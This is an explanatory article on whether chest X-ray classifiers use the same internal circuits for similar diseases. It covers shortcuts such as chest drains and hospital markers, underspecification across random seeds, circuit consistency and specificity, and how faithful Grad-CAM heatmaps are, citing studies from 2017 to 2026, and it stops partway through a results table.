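# Do chest X-ray models use the same internal circuits for similar diseases?

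## What it means for two diagnoses to have the same reason

A chest X-ray classifier is a program that takes a chest X-ray and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each finding on a fixed list, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. A hospital picks a threshold, and the program flags any image that scores above it. Nearly all of these programs are neural networks, which learn to compute the scores from large collections of labelled examples rather than from rules written by engineers. Two patients can therefore get the same flag through different internal computations, and the flag alone doesn't show whether they did.

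Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out the internal steps a model takes from input to output. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), contrasts it with behavioural study, in which researchers look only at what goes into a model and what comes out. For chest X-rays, the question is whether a model runs the same internal computation on images that get the same diagnosis, and how far that computation differs between similar diseases. Most of the tools come from work on language models and ordinary photographs, so it matters which kind of model each result concerns.

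### Three patients and a drain

Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. In a pleural effusion, fluid collects in that same space. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by passing a tube through the chest wall to let the air out, and they drain effusions in much the same way. This tube, called a chest drain, appears on the X-ray as a pale line running into the chest. It usually stays in until the lung has re-expanded, so some X-rays show the drain after the pneumothorax has gone. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) includes a report in which a chest tube "remains in place" and there is "no pneumothorax".

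Now take three patients whom a model flags for pneumothorax:

- Patient A has a pneumothorax and a drain.
- Patient B has a pneumothorax and no drain.
- Patient C has a drain and no pneumothorax.

The flags for A and B are correct, and C's is a false alarm. B has no drain, so a drain can't explain B's flag. The drain is the obvious explanation for C's flag, but a fold of skin is also possible because it can look a lot like the edge of a collapsed lung. The model could have flagged A because of the lung, the drain, or both, and checking whether the diagnosis is correct can't show which.

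All three kinds of patient appear in real data. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) sorted 25,596 test images from a public dataset by whether they showed a pneumothorax and whether they showed a drain. They counted 1,692 images like A's, 973 like B's and 10,494 like C's. The rest showed neither. On these counts, about 14% of the images with a drain show a pneumothorax, against 7% of those without, so a program that had learned only to spot drains would do better than guessing. The count for C may be unreliable, though, because people marked the drains in the images with pneumothorax, but a neural network marked them in all the others. When Pedersen and colleagues checked five images themselves, three were labeled "no drain" but clearly showed one.

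A drain is an example of a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label without being evidence of the disease. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) define a spurious correlation as one between the target and an input feature that is irrelevant to the task, and say that a shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Some of these correlations exist in the world. Doctors put drains into people with collapsed lungs, for example. Others come from how the data was collected. If one hospital sends sicker patients and its scanner stamps a code in the corner of every film, the code will predict disease only in that dataset. Unlike the drain, which is inside the patient, the stamp is also an imaging artefact, meaning something in the picture that comes from how the image was taken.

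### Labels mined from reports

Much of the research on chest X-ray models relies on four public datasets.

| Dataset | Source | Images | Patients | Positive for pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH-CXR14 | NIH Clinical Center, US, 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 | 4.7% of images |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, US, 2002–2017 | 224,316 | 65,240 | 9.2% of training studies |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, US, 2011–2016 | 377,110 | about 65,000 | 4.1% of training studies |
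| PadChest | San Juan Hospital, Alicante, Spain, 2009–2017 | 160,861 | 67,625 | about 0.4% of images |

(A study is the set of images behind one radiology report.)

For most of these images, programs extracted the labels from reports that radiologists had already written. This is difficult because radiologists spend much of a report listing what they do not see. For the NIH data, Wang and colleagues used two text-mining tools to find disease names, then applied hand-written grammatical rules to discard negated and doubtful ones. On a separate set of reports with human annotations, when one of the tools, run with a simpler negation filter, reported pneumothorax, it was right only 32% of the time. With the new rules, the figure was 90%.

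*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a labeller that finds each mention of a finding, classifies the mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and combines the mentions into one label per finding. It classifies a phrase like "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as uncertain. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) used this labeller and a second tool for the MIMIC images, and the two disagreed about pneumothorax in 1,328 training studies. *PadChest* (Bustos, 2019) has the most human input, with physicians labelling 27% of the reports by hand and a neural network labelling the rest.

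Such a label contains little information, which matters for patients A, B and C. It applies to the whole image and does not record where the disease is. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR put tubes, lines and pacemakers under a single label, "Support Devices", which is positive in 56% of CheXpert's training studies, and neither has a separate label for drains. Training adjusts the network until its scores match the labels, regardless of which image features it uses to match them. As Steinmann and colleagues point out, such a task does not specify how the network should solve it, and networks often use a shortcut when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant features.

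The images contain plenty of other candidates. Johnson and colleagues describe text that the X-ray machine burns into the picture, giving orientation, position or time. They blacked out dates and names but kept text that was radiologically useful. Their reviewers set aside some images for a second look, including some with text naming the ward, such as "MICU" (medical intensive care unit). Such text could help a network predict who is ill.

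### From pixels to a score

The older design, still very common, is the convolutional network. Irvin and colleagues used one called DenseNet121 on images of 320 by 320 pixels. Convolutional networks are built from filters, which are small grids of weights. The network slides each filter over the image, multiplies the pixels under it by the weights, and adds up the results. The sum is large wherever the image matches the filter's pattern, so each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The next layer applies new filters to those maps, and so on through the network. In networks for ordinary photographs, early layers respond to edges and deeper ones to increasingly complex patterns. The intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular image are called its activations.

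At the end the network boils each of the last maps down to a single number, for instance its average, and takes a weighted sum:

score = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the averaged activations, the w's are weights fixed by training, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The score that comes out of this last step doesn't show which maps contributed to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one map responds to the edge of a collapsed lung and adds 3 to the sum, that another responds to tubes and also adds 3, and that b is −1. Patient A, who has both, gets 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, which σ turns into a score of 0.99. Patients B and C each get 3 − 1 = 2, or 0.88, so their scores don't distinguish B's untreated collapsed lung from C's leftover tube. The usual measure of performance, AUROC, is the chance that a model scores a random diseased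 image above a random healthy one. It doesn't reveal the difference either, because it averages over all the patients. Worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy in the subgroup the model handles worst, is more revealing, but somebody has to know about the tubes before they can form the subgroups.

The newer design is the vision transformer. A common version, ViT-Base/16, cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. It adds one extra list, the CLS token, which starts out empty of image content and from which the model finally reads off its answer. There are 12 layers, and each has two kinds of part. Attention heads, 12 to a layer, copy information between patches. For every patch, a head computes a set of weights that add up to 1 and collects information from the other patches in those proportions. MLP blocks then transform the numbers at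 each patch separately. Both kinds of part add their results to a running total, the residual stream:

new total = old total + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

Each part of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so researchers can delete or replace one part's contribution and leave the others' in place.

### Activations, features, circuits

Unlike the units in the example with the lung edge and the tube, a single unit in a real network often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many activations that stand for something in the image, such as a lung edge or a tube. Barez and colleagues require that the pattern predict the presence of the thing, and that changing the pattern change the model's behaviour in the corresponding way.

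The second condition can fail unnoticed, because activity in a part of the network does not show that the part contributed to the answer. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examined all 144 attention heads of a ViT-Base/16 trained on ordinary images. One head focused on the top-left corner, where hospitals stamp text, in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. In one X-ray, it put 35% of its attention on a single patch, where an even spread would give 0.5%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi then switched off the same head in a version of the model trained for X-ray diagnosis. Only 5% of the diagnoses changed, and they changed about as often for images without the corner effect as for images with it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other heads carry the same information, but the result fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that the diagnosis does not use what this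 head detects in the corner.

A circuit is a small set of a network's parts and connections that accounts for a given behaviour, such as flagging pneumothorax. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) test a circuit in a vision transformer by leaving the circuit's connections as they are and feeding all the others activations from a copy of the image with the object edited out. They call the circuit faithful if the model performs nearly as well as before, within a small tolerance ε. In a transformer for ordinary photographs, they found faithful circuits for single classes with fewer than 10% of the connections.

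We can therefore measure whether two diagnoses have the same reason by checking whether they use the same circuit, though this measure is imperfect because one circuit could serve two different reasons. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical AI safety group, discusses a similar problem with Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test n, pick a smaller number a, raise it to the power n, divide by n, and check that the remainder is a. Every prime passes, but so do a few numbers that are not prime, such as 561, because of a coincidence among their factors. The test runs through the same steps in both cases, so a list of the steps would not tell them apart. Similarly, if one part of a network responds to any thin pale line across the lung, that part will belong to both the circuit for B's lung edge and the circuit for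 C's tube. The circuits would then match even though the reasons differ. ARC would like to show that sufficiently distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable in practice, but the post gives only about a 20% chance that a useful version of this claim is true.

### Consistency and specificity

Asking whether a model uses the same circuits for similar diseases raises two questions, which can have different answers. The first is about circuit consistency, which is whether the same circuit recurs across images with the same diagnosis. For example, does the circuit behind A's flag also appear for B and other patients with pneumothorax? The second is about circuit specificity, which is how much circuits differ between diagnoses, such as between pneumothorax and effusion or cardiomegaly.

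The distinction between consistency and specificity comes from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), which tested five language models on six tasks, including addition and school science questions. To measure consistency, Li and Subramani extracted a circuit for each example and calculated how much of it consisted of parts that recur in at least half of the examples. To measure specificity, they compared the damage from disabling a task's own circuit with the damage from disabling other tasks' circuits. When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, 89% of a typical circuit recurred, but disabling the task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's. When the parts were individual neurons, only 4% recurred, but the difference was 29 points. The numbers may differ for chest X-ray models, but the result shows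 that a high score on one measure is not evidence of a high score on the other.

A diagnosis can rely on a circuit that is consistent across patients and specific to one disease and still not be medically sound. Suppose that most pneumothorax images in some hospital contain a chest drain and that the model has learned to detect drains. The same drain circuit will recur from patient to patient and will look nothing like the circuit for an enlarged heart, but it will be detecting a treatment for pneumothorax rather than the pneumothorax itself.

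Low specificity is not always a fault. Pneumothorax and effusion both occupy the space around the lung, so it makes sense for a model to find the border of the lung once and use it for both. Radiologists also group consolidation and oedema together as opacities in the lung, and *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies* (2019) describes a classifier with such relations built into it. Żukowska and colleagues found that, in ordinary photographs, the circuits for two breeds of corgi share many more connections with each other than with the circuit for a revolver. Li and Subramani allow that shared parts may be general machinery that a model can appropriately reuse, but they warn that overlap alone does not show that two tasks use a common method, since some parts are needed for every task.

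Diseases can also occur together. Wang and colleagues note that infiltration, a vague term for hazy patches in the lung, often accompanies effusion, so circuits taken from images with both findings may overlap merely because they come from the same images. Effusion is also difficult to compare with pneumothorax. Both affect the lung border, which is a good reason for a model to use the same parts, but the model could also be detecting the chest drains used to treat both. Cardiomegaly is an easier contrast, although some patients with enlarged hearts have pacemakers, which a model could detect instead of the heart's size.

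## How similar X-rays come to be flagged for different reasons

Networks learn to use drains, markers and other shortcuts because training reinforces any cue that helps them match the labels. A training program takes a batch of labelled images, measures how far the network's scores are from the labels, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

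### Why training rewards a drain

The usual error measure for a yes-or-no label is cross-entropy. For an image with score p, the error is −ln p if the label is positive and −ln(1 − p) if it is negative, so confident mistakes produce the largest errors. Suppose that half of the training images show a pneumothorax, and that a drain appears in 75% of those images and 25% of the rest. A network that can't yet get any information from the lungs, and ignores drains, minimizes its average error, at 0.69, by giving every image a score of 0.5. If it learns to detect drains, it can lower the average error to 0.56 by giving 0.75 to images with a drain and 0.25 to images without one.

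Learning to read the lungs doesn't remove this advantage. If the lungs and the drain provide independent evidence, the best possible score is

score = σ(lung evidence + drain evidence)

where the drain evidence is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, for an image with a drain and −1.1 for an image without one. This term is zero only if drains are equally common in images with and without a pneumothorax.

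The formula also shows how a single network can flag different images for different reasons. Suppose a large collapse contributes 5 to the sum. The score is then 0.998 with a drain and 0.98 without, so the drain hardly matters. In another image, the lungs are ambiguous and contribute 0, so the score is 0.75 with a drain and 0.25 without. At a threshold of 0.5, the network, with the same weights, flags this second image only if it shows a drain.

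Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built a training set from CheXpert with roughly these proportions and trained a DenseNet-121 on it. Its AUROC was 0.995 for distinguishing patients who had a pneumothorax and a drain from patients who had neither. The AUROC fell to 0.226 for distinguishing pneumothorax patients without drains, like patient B, from drain patients without a pneumothorax, like patient C. The network therefore ranked a patient like B above a patient like C less than a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing.

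Even so, the network detected more than drains. A pure drain detector that scored 0.995 on the first comparison would have scored 0.005 on the second, because it would have ranked nearly every C above nearly every B. When Kina and Petersen rescaled the scores separately for images with and without drains, without retraining the network, both AUROCs were 0.73. The network had learned something about the lungs, but the drain was overriding it. The exact figures are less certain, since the test sets were small and most of the drain labels came from another network, which had an AUROC of 0.84 on a check of 60 images.

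### When several solutions fit equally well

In that experiment the drain carried extra information, so a network had to use it to reach the lowest error. But suppose every pneumothorax image in a dataset shows both a clear lung edge and a drain, and no other image shows either. A network could then reach the same error by relying on the edge, the drain or any mixture of the two. Testing it on held-back images from the same dataset wouldn't show which it relies on, because the two cues appear together there as well.

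D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that perform equally well on data held back from training. They compare this to solving a system with more unknowns than equations. The model that training returns can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training images.

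D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network many times, changing only the random seed. Fifty networks for ordinary photographs all had an accuracy close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the photographs, it was 2.4 points. Ten networks for detecting eye disease from retinal photographs varied more on images from a camera absent from their training data than on the standard test set. The seed also affected how much language models relied on the gender balance of people's occupations as a shortcut for working out whom a pronoun referred to. Accuracy on this task stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between the models' gender associations and real employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

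None of these were chest X-ray models, although *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) describes similar variation between seeds in medical imaging generally. If chest X-ray models also vary this way, two models with the same design, data and AUROC could flag patient A for different reasons, and a circuit found in one might not exist in the other.

### The cues in a chest X-ray

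Treatment devices such as drains, breathing tubes and pacemakers are the best-known shortcuts. According to *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026), these devices are often easier to identify than the disease and can affect a model's predictions more than the disease does.

The scanner and its settings also leave traces in the image. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network to tell which department a portable X-ray came from, and it was right on all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% of images, against 33%), so recognising the machine would help a network predict pneumonia. The researchers noticed the difference in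 equipment only afterwards, when they looked through the images.

Differences in contrast and sharpness are harder to spot and cannot be cropped out. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) developed a test for them. They randomly split 46,894 normal X-rays into two halves, changed the contrast or sharpness of one half, and trained networks to tell the halves apart. Because neither half contained disease, the networks could only learn contrast or sharpness. The researchers then ran these networks on datasets of COVID-19 X-rays. On COVIDx, a public collection, the networks separated infected from uninfected patients with an AUROC of 0.84 using sharpness and 0.81 using contrast. On three datasets assembled by medical professionals, they did little better than chance.

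A COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx scored a perfect 1.00 on its own test images and between 0.57 and 0.61 on the other three datasets. A classifier trained on patients from a single hospital group, with infected and uninfected patients from the same months, scored 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere. COVIDx may contain other shortcuts, so contrast and sharpness may not explain the whole drop.

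Markers and borders include the letters or metal tokens that technicians use to show which side is left, as well as arrows, printed text and the black edges of the image. Their effect on a model can be hard to separate from the scanner's. In PadChest, images from one manufacturer's machines also have an "R" in the corner, so Pedersen and colleagues couldn't tell whether a model was responding to the machine's noise or to the letter.

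Projection is the direction X-rays travel through the body. Technicians usually X-ray standing patients from back to front, but they often X-ray very ill patients in bed, from front to back. This changes how the heart and any fluid look, and where the shoulders and the edges of the body appear in the frame. A network can learn that X-rays taken in bed tend to come from sicker people.

Models may also rely on patient traits such as age, sex and race. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tested how well a simple statistical model could predict disease from only birth year, sex and projection, without any image. On PadChest, it reached an AUROC of 0.77 for cardiomegaly, 0.72 for effusion and 0.70 for pneumothorax. Networks can recover some of these facts from the image. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues,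 2025), a small classifier identified patients' sex from the activations of six models with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.97. As Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues point out, this doesn't prove that the models use a patient's sex when they diagnose.

### The first evidence, 2018 to 2020

Zech and colleagues' main experiment concerned pneumonia at three hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH Clinical Center and 1.0% in a network of hospitals in Indiana. A DenseNet-121 trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH images together scored an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from both, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone.

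The pooled figure can be higher than both of its parts because the pooled test includes pairs in which the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from the NIH. A network can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites. It didn't need the markers to do this, since in a typical NIH image about 36 of the 49 regions that Zech and colleagues examined were each enough to identify the source.

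The hospitals differed in their patients and labelling rules as well as their pneumonia rates, so these comparisons don't show that the difference in rates caused the problem. Zech and colleagues therefore built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUROC on new images from the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
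|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the network's scores rose on images from the two hospitals it had trained on and fell on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, but the rise at the other two hospitals is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a cue.

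*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH data. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set for drains. The AUROC was 0.940 for cases with a drain and 0.770 for cases without, but the overall figure was still 0.87 because 80% of the cases had a drain. The model therefore did worse on the cases where detection matters more, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while one with a drain is already under treatment.

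Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called the underlying problem hidden stratification, where a single label covers unlabelled subgroups that the model handles differently. An average over the whole label mostly reflects the largest subgroup. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the subgroups where models fail don't always match the information developers have about their patients, so hospital records won't always help to find the smaller ones.

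Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found some of their evidence for hidden stratification inside the network. They used a standard algorithm to group all the pneumothorax images by the similarity of their activations just before the final score. In a group where the network made few mistakes, 84% of the images had a drain, compared with 17% in a group where it made many. So images with drains tended to produce different activations from images without them, even though they had the same label.

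At the start of the pandemic, many researchers built COVID-19 detectors from images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks the same way for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), with 408 positive images taken mostly from scientific publications and negative images from the NIH. The networks lost half of their performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks trained on a second dataset, with both groups from the same region of Spain, failed similarly.

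DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the side markers between positive and negative images. Markers from positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and markers from negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top edge of the image also raised the odds. Because only the marker or the shoulders had changed, these tests are better evidence that a network used a cue than a performance gap between two groups of patients would be.

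They also found that testing at a new hospital, which had exposed the problem in Zech's study, can miss some shortcuts. Networks could recognise sex and projection at new hospitals too, and the differences in positioning between infected and uninfected patients appeared in both datasets. A model that used these cues could therefore still perform well at a new hospital. But the images also contained genuine signs of disease that a model could learn. When DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate network to turn negative images into positive-looking ones, it made the lungs cloudier and also changed the markers and borders.

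### Newer models and tests

All of these results came from convolutional networks trained on fixed lists of labels. Many newer systems are vision-language models, which take both images and text. A popular kind, based on CLIP, learns to match X-rays with their radiology reports. It can then diagnose a new X-ray by checking whether the image is closer to a phrase such as "Chest Pneumothorax" or to "Chest No Findings".

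Sourget and colleagues compared how well six such models detected pneumothoraces with and without drains. They used a version of precision and recall adjusted for how rare the disease is, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five of the models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on the cases with drains. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had done no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax in another dataset, so its result isn't evidence of robustness. Learning from reports doesn't protect models against this shortcut, perhaps because radiologists mention drains in their reports.

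The size of the gap depends on how researchers use a model. Pedersen and colleagues studied MedCLIP, one of the six, by training simple classifiers on its activations. They found AUROCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller difference than Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in 2019. They also found signs that different shortcuts appear at different depths in the network. Both studies of MedCLIP relied on the same automatic drain labels for patients without a pneumothorax, and Pedersen and colleagues found those labels unreliable.

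A gap between patients with and without drains is also ambiguous, because the patients who get drains may have larger collapses, which are easier to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a comparable gap that can be explained without a shortcut. The hip fracture network they studied caught 98% of fractures overall but only 90% of the subtle ones.

*Mask of Truth* tests for shortcuts without having to guess them in advance. Sourget and colleagues blacked out parts of 93,203 PadChest images and trained DenseNet-121 networks on the results. Even with rectangles covering the lungs in both training and test images, the networks reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. Age, sex and projection can't fully explain this, since a statistical model that used them reached only 0.72 and 0.60. For all five diseases tested, networks trained on complete images did better with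 the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible.

The effusion result is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems. The fluid collects around the lung, so some of it may lie outside the mask, and the heart is still visible when the mask follows the outline of the lungs. A network trained on complete images may also do badly on isolated lungs because it wasn't trained on images with such sharp black edges. The method doesn't find shortcuts everywhere. When Sourget and colleagues applied it to photographs of the eye and removed the optic disc, which doctors examine for glaucoma, performance fell to about chance.

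Models can also use one disease as a cue for another, which earlier studies had largely overlooked. Cooke and colleagues took X-rays with no abnormal findings and used *RoentMod*, a program that edits X-rays, to add one disease to each. They then recorded how existing models changed their scores for the other diseases. These scores changed in every model they tested. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for all the other diseases by between 20 and 58 percentile points. Two patients could therefore get the same flag for oedema (fluid in the lungs) when one has oedema and the other has a tumour.

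Some of these changes may be reasonable, because the edits can add more than the intended disease. Radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic, but 92% of those with added oedema also showed an enlarged heart, as did 35–50% of those with other added diseases. A higher cardiomegaly score would be correct for the images with enlarged hearts. A change in the hernia score after adding oedema is harder to justify.

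The editing program might also leave traces in the images. It uses the image generator RoentGen, and Zhang and colleagues' contrast detector distinguished RoentGen's images from real ones almost perfectly. Cooke and colleagues found no major change in overall pixel brightness after editing, which makes this less of a worry but doesn't rule out subtler traces.

### Different reasons can both be right

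Two X-rays can also get the same flag for different reasons that are both medically sound. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues give the example of lung cancer, a label that covers solid and partly solid tumours, some near the centre of the chest and some near its edge. A good model might well need different features to find them, and its circuits would then vary from patient to patient even if it used no shortcuts. Low circuit consistency therefore does not by itself show that something has gone wrong.

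Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models* that COVID-19 pneumonia varies in appearance and resembles many other lung diseases, so a range of internal routes would be expected. But many infected people never develop pneumonia, and their X-rays look normal. One Spanish dataset in the study has 426 images of infected patients, and 76 of these show no sign of the disease but still count as positive because the labels come from a swab test. A network trained on such images can't reduce its error on them by detecting signs of pneumonia, but it can by using a shortcut. Even accurate labels therefore push training towards shortcuts when the images show no sign of the disease.

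Whether a cue is a shortcut also depends on what the model is for. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of the water behind a bird, which is irrelevant to recognising the species from its body but relevant to classifying its habitat. Similarly, a drain is good evidence for a program that searches old records for patients who have had a collapsed lung. But in an emergency department, Zech and colleagues warn, a model that relies on drains could miss a collapsed lung that nobody has treated yet. Because doctors everywhere use drains, such a model might perform well at many hospitals and still miss these untreated cases.

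## What heatmaps and written explanations leave out

People using a model often want to know why it flagged a patient. Two common kinds of explanation are heatmaps, which colour the parts of the X-ray that contributed most to the score, and written explanations, which describe findings in the image and how they lead to the diagnosis. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the output. For patients A, B and C, a faithful explanation would have to show whether each flag came from the lung or the drain.

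Heatmaps are post-hoc, meaning a separate calculation produces them after the model computes its score. Written explanations can be post-hoc too. But many newer models write their reasoning step by step before they answer, so readers may assume the text records how the model reached the answer.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in 2017, and it became one of the most widely used heatmap methods for convolutional networks. It starts from the last set of maps inside the network, the ones that the network averages and adds up to get its score. Each map k has an activation Aₖ(i, j) at every position (i, j) of a coarse grid. Grad-CAM works out how strongly the diagnosis depends on each map, then adds the maps together in those proportions:

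αₖ = average over all positions of ∂s/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat(i, j) = max(0, α₁A₁(i, j) + α₂A₂(i, j) + …)

Here s is the weighted sum for the diagnosis, before σ turns it into a score. The derivative ∂s/∂Aₖ(i, j) is the rate at which s changes when that activation rises slightly. The max(0, …) sets to zero any position where the evidence against the diagnosis outweighs the evidence for it. A program then stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and usually rescales the values so that the highest value gets the brightest colour.

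In a network that averages each map and takes a weighted sum of the averages, αₖ is wₖ/N, where N is the number of positions. Before the blanking, the total at each position is exactly that position's share of s, excluding the constant b. So for this kind of network, Grad-CAM accurately shows where on the final grid the score came from.

### One picture for three patients

The heat at each position is a sum over all the maps, so you can't tell from it which maps contributed. The grid is also coarse. The network that Irvin and colleagues trained on CheXpert shrinks a 320 by 320 pixel image to a 10 by 10 grid, so on a film about 40 centimetres across, each cell covers about 4 centimetres. Doctors often guide a drain for a pneumothorax towards the top of the chest, where the air collects when the patient is upright, so the drain and the edge of the collapsed lung can easily fall in the same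 cell.

Suppose that they do, and take the invented network from earlier, in which one map adds 3 for a lung edge and another adds 3 for a tube:

| Patient | From the lung edge | From the drain | Heat in the cell | Heat after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

All three patients get the same heatmap, with one bright patch near the top of the lung. A doctor would probably find it convincing for each of them, including patient C, who has no pneumothorax.

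The heatmap also doesn't show how the network combined the evidence within a cell. One network might add 5 for a pale line and subtract 2 because the fine markings of the lung continue on the far side, as they usually do with a fold of skin. A simpler network might add 3 for any pale line. Both give the cell a total of 3. A network can also combine evidence in an earlier layer, for instance with a filter that responds only where an edge and a tube appear together. Because Grad-CAM blanks out negative totals, a region that counted against the diagnosis looks the same as one the network ignored.

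Heatmaps are more informative when the cues are far apart in the image. A bright patch over a side marker in the corner can't be coming from a lung edge. Heatmaps are harder to interpret when a cue overlaps the disease, as treatment devices often do.

### Early tests of heatmaps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend at all on what a network has learned. They took networks for ordinary images and replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer. Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed, as they should. Those from another method, guided backpropagation, stayed much the same even when the upper layers were random, so they couldn't have been explaining what those layers had learned. Grad-CAM's result shows that its heatmaps depend on the network's weights, but not that the highlighted region caused the answer.

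*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared heatmaps from seven methods with outlines that radiologists had drawn around ten findings. Grad-CAM generally matched the outlines best, but every method did worse than a second group of radiologists, especially on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

However, agreement with radiologists does not measure how faithfully a heatmap shows what the model used. If a model flags patient A because of the drain, a faithful heatmap will highlight the drain and score badly against the radiologists' judgments. A heatmap that always highlighted the lungs would score well whatever the model had used.

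### Checking heatmaps against edited X-rays

To judge a heatmap's faithfulness, researchers need independent evidence of which region the model used. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, obtained such evidence by editing the images. Their benchmark, MedGround-Bench, draws on three datasets in which experts had drawn boxes around findings: ImaGenome, VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR. They turned each finding into a question of the form "Is there evidence of cardiomegaly in the image?" and put 6,170 of these questions to six vision-language models. For a given model, they kept a question only if it passed three checks:

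1. The model answered correctly.
2. The answer changed after RadEdit, an image-editing program, repainted the boxed area without the finding.
3. The answer stayed the same after RadEdit repainted everything outside the box instead.

The second check shows that the model's answer depended on something inside the box. The third rules out models that change their answer after any edit at all. Xiong and colleagues ran the procedure once with the models answering directly, which left 1,880 samples, and once with the models reasoning in writing first, which left 2,060. Only about 5% of the combinations of model and question remained in each mode, for a total of 3,940 samples.

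They then tested 11 existing explanation methods on these samples. Some, like Grad-CAM, use gradients. Others use the attention weights inside the transformer, black out patches of the image to see what changes (occlusion), or simply ask the model which region it used. A program turned each heatmap into boxes around its brightest areas, and Xiong and colleagues compared these with the experts' boxes. Their main measure was the Jaccard overlap, which is the area that both sets of boxes cover divided by the area that either covers. Precision is the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the experts' boxes, and recall is the share of the experts' boxes that the method highlighted. These are some of the results for direct answers, in percent, with Xiong and colleagues' own method in the last row:

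| Method | Overlap, ImaGenome | Overlap, PadChest-GR | Overlap, VinDr-CXR | Precision, VinDr-CXR | Recall, VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 22.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 100.0 |
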